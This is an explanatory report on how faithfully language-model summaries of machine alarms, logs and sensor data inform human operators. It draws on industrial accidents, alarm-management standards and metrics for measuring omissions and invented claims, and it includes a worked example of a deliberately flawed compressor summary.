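# How Faithfully Language Models Summarise Machine Diagnostics for Human Operators

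## What is a machine-diagnostics summary, and how can it mislead?

A machine-diagnostics summary is a short text about a machine's condition, which a language model writes from the machine's alarms, logs and sensor readings (the diagnostic record). Its reader is the operator, who watches the machine and has to act on its condition: a control-room operator, a maintenance engineer, an on-call software engineer or a nurse. Organisations want these summaries because nobody can read the whole record. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) cites 1,000 alarms an hour in electricity grid control rooms, or about 167 every ten minutes. The OPC Foundation, which publishes a standard for exchanging industrial data, gives more than 10 in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, a rate beyond what an operator can handle.

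### What the record contains

The simplest entry is a sensor reading, which gives a value and the time of measurement. exida's *Alarm Management* explains that the industrial standard ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as an audible or visible sign that alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition and requires a timely response. A pump that stops in normal running is an event, not an alarm. Most alarms come from rules that engineers wrote. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of language models on maintenance decisions, gives the example of a rule that raises an alert when a temperature passes 80 °F, after which an operator has to decide what to inspect. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes similar rules at a large internet company, which also set how long a condition, such as processor load above 80%, must last before the alert fires.

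Logs are lines of text that software writes as it runs. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers, describes them as a mixture of free text, identifiers and code-like fragments that keeps changing as engineers update the software. The lines most useful for a diagnosis are often rare among the many routine messages.

A fault detector also names a probable cause. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024), from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, uses a detector called PRO-AID, which checks sensor readings against equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. PRO-AID counts a mismatch between the two sides of an equation as a symptom and uses the pattern of symptoms to identify a likely fault. Its output is a diagnosis, for example that a particular temperature sensor is faulty.

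Entries also differ in severity, a rank for how bad the consequences would be and how soon somebody must act. Severity is separate from the size of the reading, so a filter can show a high pressure drop at low severity. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, similarly classes an error as critical when the missing or altered content could plausibly change the diagnosis, the urgency or the treatment. By analogy, a critical signal in a machine's record is an item that should change what the operator does.

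Signal quality refers to whether a reading can be trusted. A flow meter that shows negative flow in a one-way pipe has probably failed, and its reading is an artefact. Language models can catch some of these bad readings. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o received sensor values as text and flagged negative flow rates as inconsistent.

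A language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeating that prediction, one token (about three quarters of a word) at a time. It has no information about a particular plant beyond its training text, so designers have to put the relevant part of the record into its input, called the context. In 2024 Dave and colleagues had to fit everything into 8,192 tokens, about 12 pages. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) used a model that accepts a million, so space is now less of a problem. But the model still produces likely text, and no step checks each sentence against the record unless someone adds one. A model may write "no other faults" only because reports on machines often end that way.

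### Where operators meet such summaries

According to *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026), language models in control rooms currently work best as backup assistants and do not run the plant. The clearest working examples come from software operations.

At the internet company, which Yu and colleagues call Company-X, a model receives the alerts that remain after a filter every minute, along with passages from system documents, explanations of the alert rules and old incident tickets. It writes a summary for on-call engineers that gives up to five alerts, a root cause, an explanation, a proposed fix and references. At the time of the paper, the filter had run for more than a year, while the summaries had been in a pilot for just over three months on one large gaming platform.

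ARGUS is a prototype for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of computers. When an alert fires, the model looks up measurements, logs and the state of the cluster, then posts a brief in the Slack channel where the on-call engineers already work. Senja and colleagues tested it on ten faults they introduced on purpose, and interviewed six engineers at a firm that chose to stay anonymous.

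Heavy industry has moved more carefully. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) describes alarm guidance for more than 300 tags, or measuring points, at Port Arthur, Texas. AI models analyse past events, alarms and plant diagrams offline, the company's own experts approve the guidance, and console operators consult it when an alarm comes up. The operators are still evaluating it. Because the guidance is prepared before an alarm occurs, it cannot include current readings, so it is similar to a live summary but not quite one.

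aLLarMa, a public demonstration tool from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), lets grid operators ask about alarms in plain English and uses a model to explain the results. The slides of EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) state that guardrails in the design "eliminate hallucinations", meaning content that a model makes up. Even if they do, an explanation can still leave out an alarm.

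### From the machine to the operator

Before an operator can act on a fault, the monitoring system has to detect signs of it, a filter or the language model has to select what to include in the summary, the model has to write the summary, and the operator has to read it. Signals can be lost at any of these steps, and the model causes only some of the losses.

Detection misses anything no rule covers. It also discards detail. Under a limit of 80 °F, readings of 81 and 120 raise the same alert, and the model cannot tell them apart unless the alert includes the value. Some delay is also normal. When staff at Argonne added a false 10 °C to a temperature sensor's output, PRO-AID's symptoms appeared about a minute later, because the detector waits until a deviation stands out from measurement noise. Rules that are too sensitive hide real alerts among false ones. Some systems at Company-X fired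 tens of thousands of alerts a day without any failure.

There are too many alerts to report them all, so the Company-X filter removes about 95%, which on the gaming platform cut the daily count from 300,000 to about 15,000. It compares each alert with an artificial one that fires every minute, and treats alerts that repeatedly occur alongside it as noise. This makes sense for alerts caused by a badly set threshold, but a real fault that has lasted for days could look much the same. On that platform, the filter reached an F1 score of 0.92 for critical alerts, where 1 would mean that it kept every critical alert and nothing else. The language model processes only the alerts that remain, and if it classes them as needing no action, the engineers get no message.

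In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), the model receives active alarms with their ages, trends, and the time left before each value reaches its limit. Disagreements between related instruments are included only when they exceed twice their recent standard deviation. A sensor that drifts slowly might stay below that threshold, in which case the model would not receive the disagreement and could not report it.

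The model can introduce its own errors when it words the summary. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) reports a case from patient monitoring in which the data showed abnormally high systolic blood pressure, but the model wrote that blood pressure "remained within normal limits". The error is hard to catch because the sentence is fluent and on the right topic.

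A correct summary can still fail to inform its reader. Four of the six engineers in the ARGUS study found the brief too dense to use in the middle of an incident. One realised during the interview that they routinely scrolled past the opening sections to the summary block. Seven of the 82 look-ups in the tests failed, and the brief lists such failures in a section that is collapsed by default, so an engineer has to click to learn which evidence is missing.

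### Omission, softening and invention

A summary is faithful when it agrees with its diagnostic record. Summaries have to leave things out, but omitting a critical signal makes them unfaithful. The grading instructions in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tell graders not to penalise a note for combining repeated statements. The same allowance suits machine summaries, which need not list every repeat of an alarm. *OmitEHR* (2026), which searches hospital summaries for omissions, asks separately whether a sentence from the record belongs in the summary and whether its content appears there, directly or indirectly. The first question is probably harder. OmitEHR learns what belongs from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past, and a plant without such an archive would need its engineers to decide.

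A summary softens a signal when it reports it as less serious or less certain than it is in the record. Whether a statement is softened therefore depends on which record it is compared with. In the Argonne test, PRO-AID diagnosed a fault in the sensor TC 117, and GPT-4 reported that diagnosis correctly. In a separate answer, based on statistics of the sensor's readings, GPT-4 wrote that there "might be a fault". That wording is softer than PRO-AID's diagnosis but fair to the statistics, which leave the cause open.

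An invention is a statement the record does not support. One ARGUS brief advised engineers to inspect the connection to Vault, a store for passwords and keys, although the evidence the system had retrieved contained no signal about Vault.

### A made-up example: compressor K-101

In this made-up example, a model summarises a record of six facts about compressor K-101: "K-101 is slightly warm and vibration is high. The standby oil pump started. Filter pressure drop is high because of dust. No other faults."

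| Diagnostic record | Severity | Summary | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing temperature 112 °C | critical | "slightly warm" | softening |
| Lubricating-oil pressure 1.1 bar, low | critical | absent | omission |
| Vibration 9.1 mm/s | high | "vibration is high" | none, but the figure is gone |
| One vibration sensor unreliable | medium | absent | omission |
| Filter pressure drop high | low | "high because of dust" | invention (the cause) |
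| Standby oil pump started | event | "started" | none |
| No matching entry | – | "No other faults" | invention (false all-clear) |

A plain count makes the summary look better than it is, because four of the six facts appear in some form but neither critical signal is reported intact. A hot bearing, low oil pressure and high vibration together suggest that the bearing is losing its lubrication. An operator who saw all three might well stop the machine, but can't recognise the pattern without the oil pressure.

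The omission also changes the meaning of a correct sentence. On many compressors, the standby oil pump starts automatically when the pressure falls, so an operator with the full record would immediately ask whether the pressure had recovered. In the summary, the pump start looks routine.

The operator can respond to the dust by cleaning a filter, but the dust explains the least severe item in the record. After reading "No other faults", the operator has no reason to open the alarm list and check. That statement fails in the same way as the reassuring line about blood pressure, but more broadly, because it covers everything the summary left out.

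A faithful version takes about as many words, so lack of space does not explain any of this. It could read: "Critical: bearing temperature 112 °C, lubricating-oil pressure low at 1.1 bar. Vibration high (9.1 mm/s); one vibration sensor unreliable. Standby oil pump started. Filter pressure drop high."

### Faithful to the record, true of the machine

Suppose a technician opens the filter on K-101 and finds it full of dust. The summary was right about the dust, but it was still unfaithful because nothing in the record supported that claim, and the next guess of that kind may be wrong. Faithfulness is also much easier to test than truth, because a checker needs only the record and the summary, whereas someone has to inspect the machine to establish the truth.

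A faithful summary can still be false. During the Argonne test, TC 117 showed a temperature 10 °C too high. A summary that repeated the figure would have matched the reading but misled the operator about the pipe. PRO-AID diagnosed a sensor fault, and a summary that included this diagnosis could be both faithful and true. Similarly, the unreliable vibration sensor on K-101 matters more than its medium severity suggests, because the operator needs to know about it to judge how far to trust the 9.1 mm/s reading.

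A summary can mislead even when every entry in the record is accurate, because the record may leave out the cause. One engineer told Senja and colleagues about a real incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that the cluster could not fetch a program image. A clean-up policy in the company's Amazon image store had deleted the image, and ARGUS had no access to Amazon's systems. Its brief was faithful to everything the model had received, but nothing in it showed the engineer that the cause lay outside the cluster.

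## What have industrial alarm failures shown about lost signals?

Critical signals failed to reach operators long before language models were used to summarise them. Lamps, alarm lists and printers also show operators only part of what a machine is doing. Accident investigators have traced several disasters partly to signals lost between machine and operator, and since the 1990s engineers have written standards on what an operator should and should not see.

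### Three Mile Island: a lamp that showed a command

Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Pressure had risen in the system that carries cooling water through the reactor, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as designed. When the pressure fell, the valve failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

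A lamp in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, not whether the valve had closed. The operators took the lamp to mean that the valve was shut and did not act on other readings that pointed to a leak. Meanwhile, emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. The operators had learned in training to hold the water in one tank, the pressuriser, at a set level, and they feared that the whole system was filling up. So they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute, which left much of the reactor core out of the water for long periods. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

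The lamp correctly showed the signal. The mistake was to read "told to close" as "closed", and a language model could easily make the same one. Machine records contain many commands, such as start commands, new set-points and restart requests. A summary that turns "close signal sent to relief valve" into "the relief valve closed" reads better and is nearly always true, but it adds a claim that isn't in the record, which has no entry for the valve's position. "Relief valve told to close, position not confirmed" is only slightly longer and gives the operator something to check.

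The alarms were little help. More than 100 went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some of the indicators they needed were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments ran off the end of their scales because they weren't designed to follow an accident. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind, longer than the leak lasted. At one point it jammed and lost part of the list. A language model that works through a queue of alerts could fall behind in the same way. Each summary would be faithful to its part of the record but hours out of date, and the operator couldn't tell unless the summary gave the time of the newest entry.

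A temporary data recorder had captured much of the missing information. The reactor's supplier had installed it when the plant started up and never removed it, and investigators later used its recordings to reconstruct the accident.

There had been warnings too. The firm that designed the control room recognised the danger of too many alarms but never dealt with it. After an incident in April 1978, an operator complained to his superiors about the control room, but the utility changed nothing. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also interfered with the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at 9% power, and a second valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes, so the incident had no serious consequences. An engineer at the supplier wrote in an internal memo that the same incident at full power could well have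 uncovered the core, but nobody passed the correct instructions on to other plants.

Davis-Besse is a reason to be cautious about short trials of AI summaries. Operators can dangerously misread a display without causing harm if the plant happens to be in a state that limits the consequences. A few months without an accident are therefore weak evidence that a summary is safe to rely on.

### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in 11 minutes

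The Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales exploded and caught fire on 24 July 1994, about five hours after a lightning storm disrupted the plant. A control valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up in the vessel behind the valve, overflowed into the flare system that burns off waste gas, and escaped through a broken pipe.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, found that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticised the screens for giving no overview of the process. Operators could look at individual parts of the plant, but no single screen showed that liquid was going into a vessel and not coming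 out.

The alarm flood was one of several causes. HSE also lists poor maintenance, a plant change whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms might have given the operators time to work out that the valve was stuck, but would not have repaired it.

Milford Haven is probably the best argument for machine-written summaries. The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, says in its *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) that the operators' failure to form an overall understanding of the incident contributed to the outcome, and that a well-designed overview display might have prevented this. A few sentences summarising the 275 alarms could have served the same purpose.

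The record listed the valve as open, so a summary that repeated the record would have pointed the operators away from the fault. To do better, the model would also need the flow and level readings, and would have to detect that they contradicted the valve's status. PRO-AID, the Argonne fault detector, checks for such contradictions. A model that receives only the alarm list has much less evidence for finding them.

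### The 2003 blackout: an alarm system that stopped without warning

Whereas the operators at Milford Haven had too many alarms, those at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had none on the afternoon of 14 August 2003, because their alarm software had stopped. According to IT World Canada, the program was the Alarm and Event Processing Routine, which gave operators visible and audible signs of events on their part of the grid. It failed without alerting them.

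The Register (2004) reported that the software failed in the early afternoon, just as the first events of the blackout were happening. A power station at Eastlake shut down unexpectedly, and three high-capacity lines short-circuited on trees that FirstEnergy had failed to trim. According to EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*, the cascade began when the company lost another line, Sammis-Star. That loss closed the high-voltage path from eastern into northern Ohio and overloaded the lines around it. The blackout cut off power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada.

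A silent failure is dangerous because an empty alarm list can mean either that nothing is wrong or that the alarm system has failed. Operators naturally assume the first, because it is true on almost every day of their careers. In a control room with close to the 1,000 alarms an hour that Kroposki cites, a few minutes of silence ought to look suspicious, but only to someone who is watching for it.

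Filters and summaries make a lost signal harder to notice, because silence becomes more normal the better they work. An engineer at Company-X who hears nothing for an hour can't tell whether the model found nothing important, received nothing or crashed. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at fixed intervals to a second, independent program, which raises an alarm when the messages stop. For a summary service, a heartbeat would prove only that the software was running. A stronger check would be to feed in a test alarm from time to time and confirm that it appears in the summary.

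Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the software. The joint US-Canadian task force wrote in its interim report that the failure "may have contributed significantly", and The Register reports that the final version lists it among the direct causes. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American Electric Reliability Council, the industry's own reliability body, instead attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, not to inanimate events such as "the alarm processor failed" or a tree touching a line.

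The two views are compatible, since the software failed and FirstEnergy had no arrangement that made its staff notice. But NERC's view is more useful to anyone who installs a summary system. A model's omission, like a tree touching a power line, only partly explains an accident. Someone has to be responsible for finding out what the model leaves out and for noticing when the model stops working.

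### How the alarm standards responded

Three documents now guide most alarm systems in the process industries. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of companies that operate industrial plants, first came out in 1999. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, in 2014. The Energy Institute wrote its guidance as a companion to EEMUA 191. The figures below are the benchmarks as of 2016.

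The standards begin by limiting what may be an alarm. EEMUA 191 requires every alarm to have a defined response and to leave the operator enough time to carry it out. A signal that only reports progress, such as a vessel reaching its working temperature, is an alert. Operators may adjust alert limits to suit how they are running the plant, but they should not be able to change alarm limits. The system should suppress alerts in an abnormal situation.

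This strictness comes from the role of alarms in a plant's defences. Automatic controls normally keep the process within its limits. If they can't, an alarm prompts the operator to act, and if the operator fails, an automatic trip shuts the equipment down. Relief valves and other mechanical protection back up the trip. But some hazards have no trip, so the operator's response to the alarm is the last line of defence, and a summary that omits the alarm removes it.

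Applying the criteria is called rationalisation. A team compares each alarm with the plant's written alarm philosophy, then keeps it, removes it, or changes its priority or trigger point. This is meant to be part of designing the system, but many companies do it years later to reduce the number of alarms, often starting with the ten most frequent.

Only a small share of alarms should be high priority, too. The benchmark is about 5% high priority, 15% medium and 80% low, with only some 20 critical alarms in the whole system. If half of all alarms were high priority, the label would not help an operator or a language model choose between them. A model that had room for five alarms in its summary and received 40 labelled "critical" would have to choose on some other basis.

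The best-known benchmarks concern how often alarms arrive. EEMUA 191 treats normal running separately from an upset, when the operator is trying to recover the plant after a disturbance.

| Situation | Alarm rate | Expected effect on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running, long-term average | more than 1 a minute | very likely unacceptable |
| | 1 every 5 minutes | manageable |
| | less than 1 every 10 minutes | very likely acceptable |
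| Upset, over 10 minutes | more than 100 | excessive, operator likely to abandon the alarm system |
| | 20–100 | hard to cope with |
| | under 10 | should be manageable |

In the last minutes at Milford Haven, alarms came at a rate of 250 every ten minutes. That is 25 times the flood threshold of 10, and two and a half times the rate at which operators are likely to abandon the alarm system.

The same benchmark can be applied to Company-X, with some caution, since EEMUA 191 was not written for software engineers. The roughly 15,000 alerts a day that remain after Company-X's filter average about 104 every ten minutes, more than any engineer could follow, so the language model has to do much of the selection. If it sent a summary every minute with the maximum of five alerts, the engineers would get 50 in ten minutes, which is still in the range classed as hard to cope with under EEMUA 191.

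Meeting the benchmarks does not make an alarm system good. The Energy Institute points out that the most important alarms are usually the rarest, so a company that works only on the frequent ones may never examine the few that matter most. A company can also reduce the count by raising a trigger point from, say, 80 to 90 degrees, and still have an alarm that operators don't know how to respond to. Average scores for summaries have the same weakness, because a model could report thousands of routine events correctly and score very well while missing an alarm that comes up once in five years.

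### Shelving, suppression and the alarms that looked redundant

Even a rationalised system produces alarms that are not useful at a particular moment, and there are two common ways to hide them. One is shelving, in which an operator temporarily removes an alarm from the list by hand, for instance because the equipment is out of service. A well-designed system brings the alarm back after a set time. Operators can easily lose track of an alarm that matters when too many are shelved, and the benchmark is an average of fewer than 30 shelved alarms.

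Suppression follows a rule that engineers have written in advance. For example, oil pressure is expected to fall when compressor K-101 stops, so a rule could suppress the low-pressure alarm whenever the compressor is stopped. Engineers call this dynamic suppression when the rule depends on the state of the plant. It is one of the main tools against alarm floods, because a single shutdown can trigger dozens of alarms.

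Hiding an alarm is risky even when it looks redundant. The Energy Institute warns that an alarm which only repeats information from elsewhere may still have an undocumented use. Experienced operators may take its early appearance as a cue to look for other symptoms of a particular problem. At complex sites such as nuclear processing plants, they may recognise the whole situation from the pattern of alarms instead of responding to each one separately.

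The start of K-101's standby oil pump is a signal of this kind. It needs no response, so by the strict definition it is not an alarm, and a team shortening the alarm list would have good grounds to remove it. But an experienced operator who sees it will check the oil pressure. EEMUA 191 accepts some alarms that call for no physical action but help operators make better decisions later. An instruction telling a language model to report only what needs action would not include this exception unless someone added it.

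### Filtering is already a form of summarising

Suppression rules shorten the record that operators see, priorities determine which alarms come first, and rationalisation determines which can appear at all. Plants have accepted this kind of selection for decades, so omission alone is not a reason to object to AI summaries. It is more useful to compare how alarm systems and AI summaries select what to show.

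With a rule, the choice of what to hide is written down in advance. A reviewer who reads the K-101 rule can ask how the control system knows that the compressor has stopped. If it relies on the stop command, the rule has the same flaw as the lamp at Three Mile Island. If the compressor kept turning after the command, the rule would hide its low oil pressure. The reviewer can have the rule use the measured shaft speed instead, test it once with the compressor turning, and expect the same result next year.

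A language model gives reviewers nothing equivalent to check. Its instructions may be fixed and documented, for example "leave out alarms that are a normal consequence of a shutdown", but the model identifies those alarms anew on each run. Most systems also draw each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns, so two runs on the same record can mention different alarms.

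Designers can remove most of that variation by having the model always choose the most likely token. This makes the output easier to reproduce, but not much easier to predict. One extra log line, or the same alarms in another order, may still change what the model mentions. Engineers can't predict these changes by reading the model's billions of numerical parameters, so they have to run it on many records and check what it omits. The rule's main advantage is that people can examine it before it hides anything, which requires more than repeatability.

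The noise filter at Company-X is less transparent than the K-101 rule. It uses a fixed method, but nobody decides alert by alert what it should remove. It is somewhere between a written rule and a language model, and engineers have to judge it largely by its results, as they would a language model.

A fixed rule also keeps hiding an alarm in situations its designers did not foresee, a weakness that models may not share. A capable model that receives the shaft speed along with the alarms might detect that a "stopped" compressor is still turning, even without being instructed to check, but it might miss this on the next run. For critical alarms, most engineers would presumably prefer a rule whose gaps they can find and fix, and some designs pass these alarms through unchanged and use the model only for the rest.

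### An unfiltered list also hides signals

Defenders of AI summaries can fairly reply that the operators at Milford Haven had every alarm in front of them, unfiltered and in the original wording, and this did not prevent the accident. Suppose that an operator needs ten seconds to read and understand an alarm. Even doing nothing else, one operator could get through only 66 of the 275 alarms in 11 minutes, and two who never read the same alarm could get through 132, which is less than half. A summary that dropped one critical alarm in ten would be bad, but on these assumptions it might still give the operators more of what they needed than the full list did.

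The sum is somewhat unfair to operators, because they do not read alarms at random. New operators take longer over each alarm, but experienced ones know which alarms matter and go to those first, which is how people cope with floods. Nobody has reviewed this filtering either, and experience can also mislead. The Energy Institute notes that operators are slower to attend to an alarm if it has recently been false, or if they believe that part of the plant is offline. Once they have a diagnosis, they tend to look for evidence that supports it and disregard the rest, much as the operators at Three Mile Island did after they saw the lamp.

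In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested how much a tidier alarm list helps. Their experiment put 92 people at a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with rationalised alarms and some without.

A summary may lose fewer signals than an alarm flood does, but its losses are harder to see. An operator whose screen fills faster than anyone can read knows that some alarms are unread and can slow the plant down, call for help or shut down the unit. An operator who reads a summary of the same ten minutes has no sign that anything is missing, just as FirstEnergy's operators had none when their alarms stopped. Designers could restore part of that warning by putting a count at the top of the summary, such as "9 of 275 alarms described", provided that ordinary code did the counting and not the model.

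## How is the faithfulness of a summary measured?

An operator can tell from a count such as "9 of 275 alarms described" how much a summary leaves out, but not whether it includes the most important alarms. To measure that, an evaluator needs a list of the facts in the record, a severity for each fact, and a rule for deciding whether the summary conveys it. This is easier for machine records than for most texts, because a control system stores its alarms as separate entries, usually with a priority. Someone evaluating notes of a conversation has to extract the facts first.

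### Recall, precision and severity

Event recall measures omission:

*event recall = events that the summary mentions ÷ all events in the record*

Claim precision measures invention, so it starts from the summary:

*claim precision = claims that the record supports ÷ all claims in the summary*

A good summary needs both high claim precision and high event recall. For compressor K-101, the single sentence "Vibration is high" would have a claim precision of 1 but an event recall of 1/6. A summary that copied the whole record and guessed at the causes would have perfect recall but poor precision.

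Neither formula takes severity into account. Severity-weighted recall gives each event a weight, and counts the event only if the summary makes it sound as serious as it is in the record:

*severity-weighted recall = weight of events conveyed at their true severity ÷ weight of all events*

The table scores the made-up K-101 summary using weights of 5 for critical events, 3 for high-severity events, 2 for medium-severity events, and 1 for low-severity or plain events.

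| Fact in the record | Weight | Mentioned? | Points at true severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing temperature 112 °C | 5 | yes | 0 |
| Lubricating-oil pressure low | 5 | no | 0 |
| Vibration 9.1 mm/s | 3 | yes | 3 |
| One vibration sensor unreliable | 2 | no | 0 |
| Filter pressure drop high | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Standby oil pump started | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 4 of 6 (0.67) | 5 of 17 (0.29) |

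The bearing temperature counts as a mention but earns no points because the summary calls 112 °C "slightly warm". The missing oil pressure carries as much weight as everything the summary got right. Adding a sentence about either the oil pressure or the unreliable sensor would have raised event recall to 0.83. Severity-weighted recall would have risen to 0.59 with the oil pressure but only 0.41 with the sensor.

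The record supports three of the summary's six claims: the high vibration, the pump start and the high filter pressure drop. It contradicts "slightly warm" and contains nothing to support the dust or "No other faults", so claim precision is 0.50. A lenient grader might accept "warm", which would raise precision to 0.67.

Event recall depends on the grader's rule too. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* counts an event only if the summary names the right measurement and explicitly indicates that it is abnormal. "Slightly warm" would probably fail that test, which would lower the recall for K-101 from 0.67 to 0.50. Published recall figures are therefore hard to compare unless their matching rules are similar.

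The unsupported claim rate, the share of reports with at least one unsupported claim, can look much worse than claim precision on the same data. If the record supports 98% of a model's claims, each report contains six claims, and the errors fall at random, about 11% of the reports will contain an unsupported claim. Operators read whole reports, so the unsupported claim rate is closer to what they experience.

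### What an average can hide

The weights are a matter of judgement, and if a critical event counted 10 points instead of 5, the K-101 summary would score 0.19 instead of 0.29. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, argues that whoever owns the process should fix the weights before seeing any test results, because it is easy to choose weights that favour a preferred system once the results are known. The paper is theoretical and concerns invoices and bank statements, but its argument applies to any record in which a few entries matter far more than the rest.

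Severity grades also need written rules. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two leading models graded the severity of the same clinical details without a rubric and reached a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Two graders with a written rubric reached 0.66, although the models and items also differed. A plant that has rationalised its alarms has already done much of this work, because its engineers gave each alarm a priority under common rules.

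Another way to avoid the problem is to report recall separately for each level of severity, which requires no weights. *RadMatch* (2026), a method for checking X-ray and scan reports, sorts findings into critical, urgent, notable and routine, and counts a finding as recalled only if the report conveys it without a major error. On K-101, recall for critical events would be zero out of two, which is hard to misread.

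*CRIMSON* (2026), also from radiology, combines weighted findings and weighted false findings in a single score with a maximum of 1. A negative score means a radiologist would probably spend more effort correcting the report than filling in a template that starts from "everything normal". Because a bad enough summary is worse than none, operators could use a similar baseline.

Lonkar proves that even a weighted average can't establish that a system is safe. If critical events make up 30% of the overall score and everything else makes up 70%, a model that misses every critical event and gets everything else right scores 0.70. It ranks above a model that gets 60% of each right, which scores 0.60. A pair like this exists for any weighting in which other things count at all. Lonkar proposes setting a separate error limit for each critical kind of fact and comparing average scores only among systems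 that meet every limit.

Because alarms arrive so unevenly, it is especially important for them whether recall is averaged over reports or over events. Suppose there are 99 quiet reports with one event each, all correctly reported, and one alarm flood with 100 events, of which the summary mentions ten. The average recall per report is 0.99, but recall over all 199 events is 0.55. A complete evaluation gives both figures, since the average per report describes a typical hour and recall over all events is much closer to recall in the hour when the operator needs help.

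### Why common text scores miss omissions

Counting events takes work, so researchers often use general-purpose scores for text. The best known, ROUGE, counts the words, or short runs of words, that a summary shares with a reference summary. A summary that leaves out a sentence from the reference scores lower because it shares fewer words with it. But *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) points out that ROUGE gives every word the same weight.

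The faithful version of the K-101 summary can serve as the reference. It has 28 words when split at spaces and hyphens. A copy that leaves out only the critical alarm, low oil pressure, loses seven words and keeps 75%. A copy that leaves out the pump start and the filter loses eight words and keeps 71%, so it scores lower even though it includes the critical alarm.

Counting single words also ignores their order. "Oil pressure is low and vibration is high" and "oil pressure is high and vibration is low" contain the same words, so one would get a perfect score as a summary of the other. Newer scores handle synonyms better by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. But Malin and colleagues note that sentences on the same subject can get high similarity scores even when they state different facts.

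*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores on short texts that models wrote from small sets of facts. The scores that rely on a reference correlated fairly well with each other (0.62 to 0.92), but their correlation with a judge model that checked each text against the facts was only 0.06 to 0.36.

Entailment models seem closer to what is needed. They classify whether one text follows from another, and evaluators normally use them to check whether the summary follows from the record. This catches many inventions but misses omissions, because deleting the oil pressure from a faithful summary leaves sentences that still follow from the record. To catch omissions, the evaluator can check whether each fact in the record follows from the summary, which is in effect event recall with a model doing the matching.

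Clarity ratings are even less suited to measuring faithfulness. The K-101 summary is short, tidy and easy to read, and would be whatever the actual oil pressure was. In the dementia-monitoring benchmark that supplied the matching rule above, neither clarity ratings nor two automatic consistency scores correlated with event recall.

All these methods inspect the text of the summary, so they cannot detect omissions. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests for omissions by changing the source. It replaces one fact with alternatives of the same type, keeps the summary fixed, and measures how much the probability a language model assigns to the summary changes. For K-101, an evaluator could change the oil pressure in the record from 1.1 bar to 2.8 bar. If the summary gives the pressure as 1.1 bar, its probability should fall sharply. If the summary doesn't mention the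 pressure, its probability should change little. Karkehabadi and colleagues tried this on 80 pairs of matched summaries, one covering a fact and the other omitting it. The method requires a list of facts to test and access to a model's probabilities.

### What an LLM judge can see

Most evaluators now use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. The errors it can detect depend first on the input it receives.

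| The judge receives | What it can find in the K-101 summary | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the summary | unclear wording, internal contradictions | the absent oil pressure and the invented dust |
| The summary and a reference summary | differences from the reference | any error or omission that the reference shares |
| The summary and the record | in principle, every omission, softening and invention | in practice, many omissions |

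A reference helps a judge. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested this on general writing tasks, not summaries of data. One method of judging against a reference was 77.7% accurate, compared with 72.3% for a basic judge without one. Another such method raised agreement between different judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026), which covers log summaries, also gives its two judges a reference, but not the logs.

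Scoring a summary against a reference treats the reference as correct, even where it contains errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compared 98 clinician-written reference notes with the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections of notes averaged 10.7 and 7.1 discrepancies per note. A judge that relied on those notes would penalise a model for including a fact the clinician forgot, but not for omitting it.

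Giving the judge the record removes that problem, but judges still often miss omissions. The same study made pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one with a single planted error, and measured how often a judge with the transcript gave the flawed note the lower score. Chance would give a rate of 0.50. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

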